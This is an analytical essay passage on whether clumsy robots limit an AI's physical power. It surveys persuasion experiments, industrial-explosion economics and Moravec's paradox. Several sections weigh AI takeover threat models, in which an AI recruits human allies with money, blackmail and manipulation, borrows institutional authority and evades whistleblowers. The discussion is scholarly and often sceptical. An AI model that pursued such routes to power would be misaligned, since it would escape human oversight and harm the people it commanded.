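To reduce the danger from falls, companies can make the robot lighter, as 1X has done, but a light robot cannot carry much or support an elderly person getting out of bed. They can also keep people away from the robot, as Agility still does by running its humanoids inside safety enclosures. The danger of falls therefore restricts where companies can sell humanoids more than it restricts what an AI could do with them. It matters a great deal in a nursing home but much less in a factory with no people inside.

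### How long machines take to spread

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) forecast that the dexterity of robots in actual use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", though he added that it may improve markedly by then. The current problems he listed include batteries that last minutes and robots that cannot get up after a fall or recharge themselves. Scientific American reports, however, that a humanoid from the Chinese company UBTECH can swap its own battery. The magazine also quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who by contrast called the remaining gap "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025.

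Brooks's longer argument is that technology spreads slowly. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), he writes that a new research idea takes ten to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, though hype can build much faster. Going from a well-engineered product to mass use typically takes another 20 years or more, even for software, and longer for hardware. Reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of use at scale, as it did with electricity in the home and shipping containers. Brooks heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and in August 2026 driverless taxis were still a tiny fraction of the cars in San Francisco.

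Brooks does not expect robot prices to fall the way computer prices did. Computers became cheap because engineers could keep shrinking the parts of a chip while it did the same work. A robot that lifts heavy boxes can't keep shrinking in this way, because it has to stay strong enough to lift them. In a passage that the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Brooks concedes that today's machines may be about four times as large as they need to be, so the price might eventually fall by a factor of four.

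When a reader suggested that AI was shortening these cycles, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. That is a fair warning about hype, but it does not address the reader's suggestion. People did all the research in his examples, and the research stage could well become shorter if AI does much of that work. The historical record is a better guide to the later stages, where progress depends on factories, repair crews and customers who see no reason to change.

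Even there, hardware sometimes spreads quickly. Brooks writes in his scorecard that he failed to foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9. The rocket flew 46 times in its first eight years and more than 500 times in the next eight. About half of those later flights carried SpaceX's own cargo, mainly internet satellites, so the company did not have to wait for thousands of separate buyers to decide. An AI that controlled both the factory and the customer might have the same advantage.

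### The people who keep the servers running

Brooks writes about products and investment, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that weak robotics limits AI's power over people. In *Why I'm not worried about AI taking over the world*, a 2023 essay for Understanding AI, he pointed out that few if any robots could repair overhead power lines or underground fibre cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. People do this work, and AI cannot run without it, so software that attacked people would endanger its own supply of electricity and spare parts.

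In the discussion below the essay, Lee imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million virtual workers trying to build a robot army. A large factory would need a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. The workers would realise what they were making, and some would report it. Building on a remote island would first require a port and an airport, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops could make light weapons but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war. Lee concluded that somebody would notice and stop the project long before it threatened the world.

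This is a good argument against a sudden, open war on humanity, but it is less convincing if the AI has no need to hide. Companies now build humanoid robots openly, with permits and willing staff, so a robot factory is no longer suspicious in itself. An AI could also have power over people while depending on them, just as governments rely on other people to repair their power lines. Lee accepts that AI could be dangerous if people put it in charge of weapons and key infrastructure, and he proposes that they avoid doing so. He later debated the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra on how long AI will depend on people, in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

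### From slow robots to limited power

The full inference runs as follows:

1. Keeping AI running and changing the material world on a large scale both take a great deal of skilled physical work.
2. Robots will not be able to do most of this work for decades. (People who expect AI to design and build better robots deny this.)
3. An AI cannot get people to do the work for ends that they would reject. (People who think power needs no body deny this.)
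4. Therefore, an AI's physical leverage will remain limited for decades, however well it reasons.

Nearly all the evidence from Brooks and Newman concerns how good robots are and how fast they will improve. It doesn't settle whether people would cooperate with an AI, and if they would, the conclusion fails. "Decades" is also one of the more cautious forecasts. In 2026, Understanding AI predicted that the remaining problems would take "many years — maybe even decades", and in 2018 Brooks himself predicted that dexterous robot hands would be generally available between 2030 and 2040.

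### Changing the work to suit the robot

Another objection is that robots may not need good hands if people redesign the work. The best example, from Brooks, is the suction cup, which cannot button a shirt but has become much better at picking packages out of jumbled piles. Packaging companies now choose plastics that will not tear under the suction. Once the robot has chosen where to place the cup, it can work almost open loop, with little sensor feedback, because the soft cup and the soft bag adjust to each other.

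Many roboticists prefer specialised robots to humanoids. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin said that humanoids are "rarely the correct solution for an application", and Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol preferred groups of specialised robots that work together. Brooks agrees, and expects large markets for machines that handle only fruit, clothing or small mechanical parts. His case against humanoids disputes the promise that they will take over existing jobs without changes to their surroundings. It does not show that a world rebuilt for simpler robots would need human hands.

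But rebuilding it is slow physical work too. Understanding AI reports that the price of a robot has historically been well under half the cost of putting it to use. Much of what robots would work on has also already been built. The builders of a new data centre could choose racks from which a simple gripper can pull a failed server, but a power line through a forest follows a route chosen decades ago, and after a storm the repair crew has to deal with whatever has fallen on it.

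## The view that power needs no body: command, persuasion and money

A general can win a battle without personally firing a shot, and a chief executive can open a factory without laying a brick, because other people carry out their orders. An AI that people obeyed in the same way could have great influence over the physical world even while its robots were still bad at simple tasks such as laundry. The case for a lasting physical limit on AI assumes that people would not do an AI's work for ends they reject, and political history gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

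### How the few command the many

In *Anti-Dictator*, an essay he wrote as a student in France in about 1552, Étienne de La Boétie asked why a million people would serve a tyrant who has "only two eyes, only two hands, only one body". He answered that the subjects themselves give the tyrant more eyes and hands by spying and fighting for him. He argued that they could free themselves without attacking the tyrant, because he would fall if they stopped obeying.

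La Boétie's essay, better known as *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, later explains why a tyrant's subjects keep obeying. The tyrant listens to five or six people, who share in his profits. Six hundred more profit under them, and under those are six thousand who run the provinces and the finances. The tyrant has to win over only the first five or six himself. They are also the people best placed to kill him, and La Boétie claimed that more Roman emperors were killed by their own guards than were saved by them.

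The Scottish philosopher David Hume reached a similar view two centuries later in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He reasoned that the governed always outnumber their governors and so always have force on their side, which leaves rulers with only opinion to support them. A sultan might drive unarmed subjects like cattle, but he must have led his guards by persuasion. The opinions that matter, Hume thought, are that the government is useful, that it has a right to rule, and that people have a right to their property. Reward, fear and affection add to a ruler's authority but cannot create it. A tyrant's own bodily force "can reach but a small way", so people who fear him are really afraid of the others who would obey him.

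This supports the view that power needs no body, because a ruler's physical strength contributes almost nothing to their power. But it also shows that rulers depend on much else, including people's belief in their right to rule. Hume observed that people grant this right mostly to long-established governments, and an AI would have no such history.

### "How can AIs be dangerous without bodies?"

Kyle Munkittrick stated the opposing view plainly in Discover's *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*: "I can't see how AGI gets hands." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) Munkittrick doubted that an AI would fool the scientists who built it, and thought that fooling them would matter little, since a few deceived people could not give it an economy that runs without human workers.

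Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has replied that an AI unable to pull levers could get people to pull them. According to MIT Sloan, he said that by manipulating people "you can invade a building in Washington without ever going there yourself". If Hinton meant the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, the example is weaker than it sounds, because that crowd supported a sitting president, who had an office and a following as well as skill at persuasion.

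The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI that can raise its own intelligence can use it to develop any other mental ability, including social skills such as empathy and political judgement. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction loosely based on the book, adds that Hitler took over a continent with the help of oratory, and suggests that an intellect far beyond ours should do no worse. The system's physical power gets less support. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a reconstruction from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, includes the premise that the system would have the "cognitive and physical means" to control any resource on Earth, including humans, which already assumes that a lack of hands would not stop it.

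Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI could defeat humanity without having bodies or being cleverer than people. His *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on the blog Cold Takes, describes a hypothetical AI that can do anything a person can do when working remotely. He estimated that the computing power needed to create the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money from research and trading, operate machines remotely and recruit human allies, who would legally own any property the AIs used. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, and thinks we should worry about those people even though they could never touch anything here.

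The comparison is a good answer to the claim that a mind without a body is harmless, but it does not show that the other planet would win. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to defeat humanity and will coordinate to do it, and he calls the details speculative. Everyone the other planet hired would also live on Earth, where neighbours might notice them and police might stop them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are more certain. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the chapter on a conflict with superintelligent AI is titled "We'd Lose", and the book's publicity compares the contest to a modern chess program beating the best human players. But chess pieces always move as the player directs, and the dispute is about whether people would obey an AI. The review in Lawfare lists whether an AI takeover would succeed as one of three questions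 that the book leaves open.

### What an order needs

An order changes something only if the person giving it can reach the people who will carry it out, and those people have a reason to obey. Unless they are unusually devoted, someone also has to check their work and punish those who defect.

AI systems have a way to affect the physical world by default, because people build them in order to act on their output. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a superintelligence sealed in a cave with no internet connection, which might be safe but would be useless. If its keepers ask it for a cancer cure and manufacture the chemical it describes, its output will physically affect millions of people.

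Money is the means of getting people to obey that an AI could most easily acquire. The same FAQ gives the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified designer of Bitcoin, who became a multibillionaire after describing the currency on an internet forum. Nobody had to meet Nakamoto. But turning a fortune into factories takes banks, contracts and land titles, and a government can freeze the accounts. Money would not give an AI control of a state either, since, as Hume remarked, reward cannot create authority over the public. It might still get the AI a workforce, because an employer needs only particular people to obey.

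An AI most clearly lacks legal authority. No court will enforce orders that an AI gives in its own name, so they have the force of law only when an officeholder adopts them. An AI could make threats without holding office, and Karnofsky includes blackmail among the ways an AI might recruit allies. But a person under threat has a strong reason to go to the police, and an AI with no other followers would have nobody to send to enforce the threat in person.

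With Karnofsky's numbers, an AI could monitor its workers more closely than a human employer could, by giving each one a full-time supervisor that read every message and invoice. Checking the physical work would be harder, because the supervisor would know only what it learned from cameras, sensors and the workers themselves. Suchman's photocopier had the same problem. The AI could pay a second person to inspect the first one's work, but it would then have to rely on the second person's report.

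The view that power needs no body is weakest on punishment. An AI can withhold payment and refuse to hire someone again, which is enough for ordinary jobs such as delivering a parcel. In a project that most people would oppose, however, the danger is that a worker tells the authorities, and the loss of a day's wages will not prevent that. States deter such people with prison and gangs do it with violence, but both methods need more people to carry them out.

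### What the persuasion trials found

People who trust an AI, or share the cause it promotes, might work for it without much pay or supervision. Critics of takeover scenarios doubt that an AI could inspire such loyalty. They argue that Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler won obedience through personal presence, oratory and a record of success, and that text or video may not have the same effect. They also question how an AI would learn to handle people, since humans need years of practice and the usual training methods seem poorly suited to teaching this skill.

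The doubt about training now looks too strong. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, shifted opinion by 11.8 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Other leading models shifted it by about nine to 10.5 points.

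The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used more than 56,000 conversations to build a second model that predicted how far each possible reply would shift a person's view. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, level with a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. If models like this can learn to persuade so well, people opposing a powerful AI could use them too.

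Some other results count against the idea of an irresistible manipulator. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than one point to its persuasive effect. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In one experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. That is a lasting change of opinion, but a leader who needs people to work for years would have to keep renewing it, and false claims become riskier as listeners have time to check them.

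None of this measured what people did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people signed petitions, in two preregistered experiments on 14,779 British adults. An AI tried to get participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group talked with an AI about something neutral. Signing meant going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive messages from the campaign. Conversations averaged seven minutes and raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

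These effects are large, comparable to those of face-to-face canvassing and often bigger, but they were almost unrelated to changes of opinion. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was only 0.05. In the second experiment, supplying information was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while the changes of opinion came mainly from people who did not. We therefore cannot infer from the 2025 results how many people would act on an AI's request.

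The 2026 experiments are weak evidence that people would obey an AI's orders. The task most like work was clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the campaign. The AI's persuasion added 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. All the participants were paid to take part, so the AI did not have to win their attention, and none of the actions took much effort or sacrifice. An order to a soldier or a builder may require months of effort, some danger, and loyalty when friends object.

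The size of the effect also matters differently for public and secret projects. Twenty extra signatures from every hundred people would transform a public campaign, which loses little when the others refuse. A secret project can fail if one person refuses and tells others about it. An AI could contact huge numbers of people to find the few who are willing, but each contact would risk exposing the project.

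### Withdrawn obedience and borrowed authority

The main objection to this view is that words move people only when institutions stand behind them, and that followers can stop following. Critics point out that Vladimir Putin, who already has a state and an army, still struggles to impose his will on neighbouring countries. An AI with territory would face blockade and sanctions. One without territory could use a human front man, but it would then depend on that person as La Boétie's emperors depended on their guards. An AI copied across many servers would be harder to kill than an emperor, but the servers would still need technicians, who can refuse to work.

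The usual reply is that an AI can work through institutions that people already obey. Karnofsky expects companies to use AIs throughout the economy, including in senior decision-making, because it is profitable. A worker in such a company follows a manager, who follows a plan that an AI wrote. The company supplies the wages, contracts, auditors and power to dismiss people, so the AI needs none of its own. Others who think takeover is possible add that rival companies and governments will hand over more decisions to systems they do not understand, for fear of falling behind. On this account, AIs would be contending with institutions, and individuals could offer little resistance once those had failed.

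La Boétie's remedy, refusing to obey, works only if people know whom they are serving, as a tyrant's subjects do. An engineer who receives a purchase order from head office has no reason to refuse it and may never learn that an AI drafted it.

An AI that borrows someone's authority is also bound by its limits. A purchasing manager's authority covers orders for supplies such as steel but doesn't extend to military decisions, and people are likely to question an instruction far outside the usual business. An AI would therefore have the most influence where its aims looked like the institution's ordinary work.

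Physical work also takes time, even when people obey. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from initial design to production at scale, although a rich government was paying for it and the workforce was willing.

Human workers would also use their own judgement. Some soldiers will refuse to fire on civilians even under a direct order, and an institution fails if enough of its staff walk out. Replacing these people with machines would remove this check, whoever was in command. If an AI had aims that most people would reject, capable robots might be useful to it mainly because they could not refuse orders.

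## The view that the gap will close because AI will build the robots

Some people expect the weakness of robots to be temporary. An AI that could do an engineer's work could design better robots and plan the factories to make them, and those robots could then build more factories. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) call this feedback loop an industrial explosion. *The Industrial Explosion*, which they wrote for the research group Forethought and present as a rough note, explains how the loop could start while robots are still clumsy.

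### Three stages

The first stage is AI-directed human labour. Workers carry phones or other sensors, which an AI uses to monitor and advise them as they work. The AI also reorganises factories and coordinates large numbers of people on a single project. This stage requires better AI reasoning but not better robots, although it assumes people will accept such close direction and work well under it.

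In the second stage, machines take over all physical work, including the making of more machines. The factories copy themselves as a network, with some making parts for the machines that make parts for others, so no single robot has to copy itself. Many of these machines would look nothing like people.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things from very small pieces. Small things can generally be built faster than large ones. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that machines might eventually double in days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But the fruit fly's speed is weak evidence for this, because a fruit fly only has to make more fruit flies from food that is already there, while the machines would also have to make power stations.

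Davidson and Hadshar expect the physical loop to start later than the loop in which AI improves AI software, because software research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work, leaves more records to learn from, and avoids the practical difficulties of working in real places. They also expect the physical loop to run more slowly. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but manufacturers would need years to make millions of copies of the first good humanoid robot. Robot technology may also improve more slowly, doubling in efficiency every one to four years, compared with about two years for AI chips and a year or less for AI algorithms. Because those ranges overlap, manufacturing time is the stronger reason to expect a slower physical loop.

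### A tenfold gain from the same hands

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over the work. They multiply a factor of 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run firms, and 2 for office workers who move into manual jobs after AI takes their old ones. They round the product, 12, to about 10.

The factor for individual workers comes from studies of how much output varies within a firm. In mostly manual jobs, someone three standard deviations above the mean (better than all but about one worker in 740) produces 1.6 to 1.9 times the average. The estimate therefore assumes that advice could make an average bricklayer nearly as productive as the best among hundreds. Some of the difference comes from strength and practice, which advice cannot supply. One objection to *The Industrial Explosion* on the forum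 LessWrong was that a bell curve understates how good the best workers are. The reply was that studies mostly find a bell curve, except in elite office jobs.

The factor of 3 is based on differences between firms. Raising a firm's productivity by two standard deviations would multiply its output by 1.7 to 3.7. But the best firms probably have better workers, and the first factor already includes this. They also have better equipment, and Davidson and Hadshar accept that AI could not improve equipment quickly without advanced robots.

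Doubling the manual workforce looks hardest to justify. One LessWrong reader pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, and that many office workers might prefer unemployment to manual work. The new manual workers would also need tools, since two people who share an excavator do not dig twice as much as one unless they work in shifts.

With more cautious factors of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.2, output would still roughly triple, even if no robot improved.

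### From six years to one

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long the world's stock of robots would take to double. The latest doubling had taken six years when they wrote. Growth has not sped up since. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted 5 million industrial robots in factories in 2025, up 9% in a year. At that pace, the stock doubles in about eight years.

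Davidson and Hadshar tentatively suggest that fully automated production could cut this to about a year, even with today's physical technology. One of their calculations starts from 2022, when US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, manufacturers would need about two years to produce as much capital as they use. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less, mainly because AI would manage the factories better. But much of US manufacturing makes things like food and medicines, and those plants could not switch to making machine tools. The appendix with these calculations ends with an estimate of "a few years" for the first doublings, so the one-year figure is a rough guess.

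They expect the number of robots to grow faster as manufacturers gain experience and costs fall. They estimate that the growth rate would double after the number of robots had doubled one to five times.

### From remote work to robots

All this assumes that AI can control the robots. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a sufficiently general AI could. Binder defines AGI as an AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and considers today's systems far from it. An AGI could do every job that people now do remotely, from mechanical engineering to animation. Those jobs require spatial reasoning, real-time control and a sense of how objects will move. Binder concludes that an AI with these skills could also operate a robot.

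Binder thinks the hardware is already good enough. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to build structures under water and perform surgery. In each case a person guided the machine's hands using their own perception and judgement. Some amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. These examples are a good reply to Brooks's argument that robots need hands as sensitive as ours, at least for work that doesn't have to be quick or delicate.

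The manipulators are weaker evidence about cost. Binder accepts that remote control was worth paying for only where a person could not be present. Handling radioactive material behind a shield shows that a mechanical hand can do skilled work, but not that it can work quickly or last for years in ordinary factory use.

Binder's inference from remote work to robots depends on which jobs count as remote. Someone who steers a submersible from a ship is working remotely. If AGI must be able to do that job, it can operate machines by definition, and the dispute is only about when AGI will arrive. If AGI only has to do desk work, the inference is a prediction, and Moravec's paradox is a reason to doubt it.

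### How fast could machines copy an economy?

Binder next asks how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. At present there is little point in building factories that nobody can staff. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, similarly argues that factories can double physical capital in weeks or months, but that the number of workers grows much more slowly.

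Binder calculates the possible speed using input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. One set of tables shows what each industry buys from every other industry, and another shows the buildings and equipment each industry needs. In 1945 Leontief used such tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

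A small example shows how the method works. Imagine an economy that makes only steel and machines, with free labour:

- Making $1 of steel a year uses up 20 cents of steel and takes $2 of installed machines.
- Making $1 of machines a year uses up 40 cents of steel and takes $1 of installed machines.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year, and the economy starts with $200 of them.

Suppose the steel mills have $140 worth of the machines and the machine-builders have $60 worth. The mills make $70 worth of steel, more than anyone can use, and the machine-builders make $60 worth of machines. Of those new machines, $20 worth replace worn-out ones, so the total stock grows by $40, or 20%.

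If the split is reversed, the mills make only $30 of steel and use $6 of it themselves, which leaves enough for $60 of new machines. Growth is again 20%, this time because a steel shortage idles more than half of the machine-builders' equipment.

An even split works best. The mills make $50 of steel, keep $10 and sell $40 to the machine-builders, who make $100 of machines. After replacements, the stock grows by $80, or 40%. If the economy keeps these proportions and reinvests everything, it doubles in about two years.

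The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this maximum rate for any number of industries. The solution is the mix of outputs at which every industry grows at the same rate and nothing goes to waste:

(I − A − D)v = gBv

Here v lists each industry's output, A gives the inputs used up, D gives the replacement of worn-out equipment, and B gives the equipment each industry needs. I is the identity matrix, which leaves v unchanged. The left side is the output left to invest, and the right side is the investment needed to grow at rate g. In the example, $80 of machines are left to invest and the industries need $200, so g is 80/200, or 40% a year.

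Binder applied this method to 2017 US tables covering 402 industries. An automated economy that reinvested all its output could double that output about once a year, and one that reinvested half could double it every 20 months. These figures measure physical output rather than GDP, because prices would change too much for GDP to mean much. They also assume no new technology beyond the robots and AI that replace workers. The economists Trammell and Korinek likewise find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, whereas automating research alone might not.

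The economy in this calculation is very different from today's. Binder's more technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), shows machinery growing from about 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to almost 20%. The transition takes time, and in Part 2 of the series, energy output first doubles after about four years and doubles again about two years later.

None of this makes full automation likely. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how probable it is. Binder partly agrees, and calls the idea that full automation will happen "a claim about technology rather than economics".

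### Does a robot pay for itself in six weeks?

Binder also argues that machine labour would be cheap. Suppose a $30,000 robot replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. If it works all 168 hours of the week, it does $5,040 of work and pays for itself in just under six weeks. This calculation assumes that the robot works as fast as a person, never breaks down and needs nobody to watch it. The table below changes these assumptions one at a time, using illustrative figures. Each row keeps the changes above it, except that the last row replaces the previous row's assumption about supervision.

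| Assumption | Weekly value after costs | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's case | $5,040 | 6 weeks |
| Works at half a person's speed | $2,520 | 12 weeks |
| Out of action a quarter of the time | $1,890 | 16 weeks |
| Repairs cost $15,000 a year | about $1,600 | 19 weeks |
| One $30-an-hour supervisor for four robots | about $660 | 46 weeks |
| One supervisor for two robots | a loss | never |

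Investors would still welcome a 46-week payback, though installing a robot has often cost more than the robot itself. The cost of supervision matters most. On most of Holson's challenges, Physical Intelligence's robot worked at up to a quarter of a person's speed. At that speed a robot does $7.50 of work an hour, which only covers its share of the wages of one person supervising four robots. In Binder's scenario an AI supervises the robots, so the short payback depends on AI already being able to control robots reliably.

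Expensive robots would slow the whole economy less than the table might suggest, because most of the capital it has to reproduce is buildings, machinery and power plants. According to Binder's article, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. In the technical series, however, the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1 with factories used as intensively as they are now.

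### The tasks that stay human

Some physical tasks may remain hard to automate for a long time. Binder replies that if people still have to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 can move to it, so production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect a much smaller gain. The two Stanford economists treat tasks as weak links, so that a plentiful supply of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far it can. At 0, production needs every task in fixed proportions, and at 1 or above no task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If machines could do 95% of tasks in unlimited amounts, output would be multiplied by

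20^(σ/(1−σ)) = 20^(0.3/0.7) ≈ 3.6

The two results differ mainly because of what happens to the workers. The formula holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, whereas Binder moves all the freed workers into those tasks. With that change, Jones and Tonetti's own model would allow a more than 20-fold rise. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether, and how soon, freed workers can learn the remaining tasks, such as an accountant becoming an electrician. Jones and Tonetti name rewiring a renovated building as a task that people will probably still do for decades. Direction from AI might help an accountant learn it, which is one reason the first stage of the industrial explosion matters to the second.

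In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth explodes only once the last weak links are gone. That happens around 2060 if the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has. If AI continues the broader historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply on the blog Bayesian Investor, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. The reply's argument is that AI will be more general than earlier machines. This disagreement cannot be settled with historical data, because no earlier machine could take on a new job without a redesign.

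Weak links slow construction more than destruction, so an AI that could not build an economy might still disrupt one. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may make the risks of AI arrive sooner, because damage to one link can severely harm the whole chain.

### Gearboxes, energy and permission

Brooks expects new hardware to take decades to spread. Binder answers that a delay of a few years matters little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Binder also argues that AI workers will spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars. The comparison with labourers is plausible for software, but robot bodies are manufactured goods, like cars.

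*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, considers what would happen if demand for capable robots soared at the end of 2027. Manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China, and usually two years or more in the West. Even if robot makers bought the world's entire current supply of precision gearboxes, which let a small motor move a heavy limb, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière judge that output could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Working round the clock, 10 million robots would put in as many hours as about 44 million full-time workers, but billions of people do physical work.

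The report assumes that people run the expansion, so a highly capable AI might do better. But the gearboxes show a weakness in Binder's method. Each industry in an input-output table covers many products, so averaging can hide a shortage of one part. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised this problem about advanced computer chips. Binder doubted that chips would limit growth, but had not studied them in detail and accepted that grouping them into a larger sector might be hiding the bottleneck.

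Minerals look like less of a problem, because mining is only about 1% of output and manufacturers can often replace scarce copper with aluminium. Oil is harder to replace, and building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. In Binder's model, switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. A reader objected that four hours is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so the true delay would be longer.

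Governments could also block the expansion. Binder thinks regulation would slow it but not stop it, because a country that permitted the robots would soon outproduce those that banned them, and a two-year lead would mean four times the output. Governments would have the most control in the early years, while the factories still needed human builders, imported parts and planning permission.

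## Is Moravec's paradox true, and what explains it?

How long the sensorimotor gap lasts depends partly on its cause. If seeing and handling objects are fundamentally hard, robots will probably stay clumsy for a long time, as Brooks expects. If engineers have only lacked fast enough computers or the right training data, the gap could close soon after they get them. Researchers have proposed four main causes: evolution, too little computing power, knowledge that people cannot put into words, and a lack of training data.

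### A billion years of practice

In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold "a billion years of experience" of the world, while abstract thought is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". Natural selection has made almost everyone superb at seeing and moving, so a machine must be superb to match us, but even a mediocre machine can beat us at abstract reasoning because we are beginners at it. On this view, chess was never very hard and seemed so only because people are bad at it.

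If abilities are harder to engineer the longer evolution has worked on them, machines should acquire the oldest ones last. The record fits this only loosely. Running is far older than using tools, yet a robot has outrun Usain Bolt while no robot can reliably do the laundry. Vision is far older than language, but computers could recognise objects years before they could hold a fluent conversation. The time evolution took is also a poor guide to how long engineers will need, because engineers can copy a finished design instead of relying on small random changes.

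### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave a second explanation, with numbers. He started from the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain. Each reports on edges or movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each report, so matching the retina would take

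1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second

Matching the retina's computing would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size, matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS.

From 1960 to 1990, the computers available to most AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS, because researchers on tight budgets bought cheaper machines as computers improved. Moravec estimated that people do general calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS. A 1-MIPS computer was therefore over a million times as fast as a person at arithmetic, but had only a thousandth of the power needed to match one retina. This explains the early contrast between algebra and vision better than the age of each ability does.

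Moravec found support for his estimate in Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent way to measure that fraction, so Deep Blue is weak evidence for his estimate.

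Moravec compared the growth of computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving were in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks. He expected the flood to cover the peaks within half a century, and home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

The best graphics cards for home computers now do about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, roughly what Moravec estimated it would take to match a human brain. That computing power arrived when he predicted, but skilled robot hands did not. AI is also matching people at social interaction sooner than at hand-eye coordination, since models can already persuade people to sign petitions about as well as canvassers can. Either computing power alone was not enough for robot dexterity, or Moravec's estimate was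 too low. He accepted that his figure was probably too small to simulate real neurons, and assumed that very efficient programs would imitate whole groups of them.

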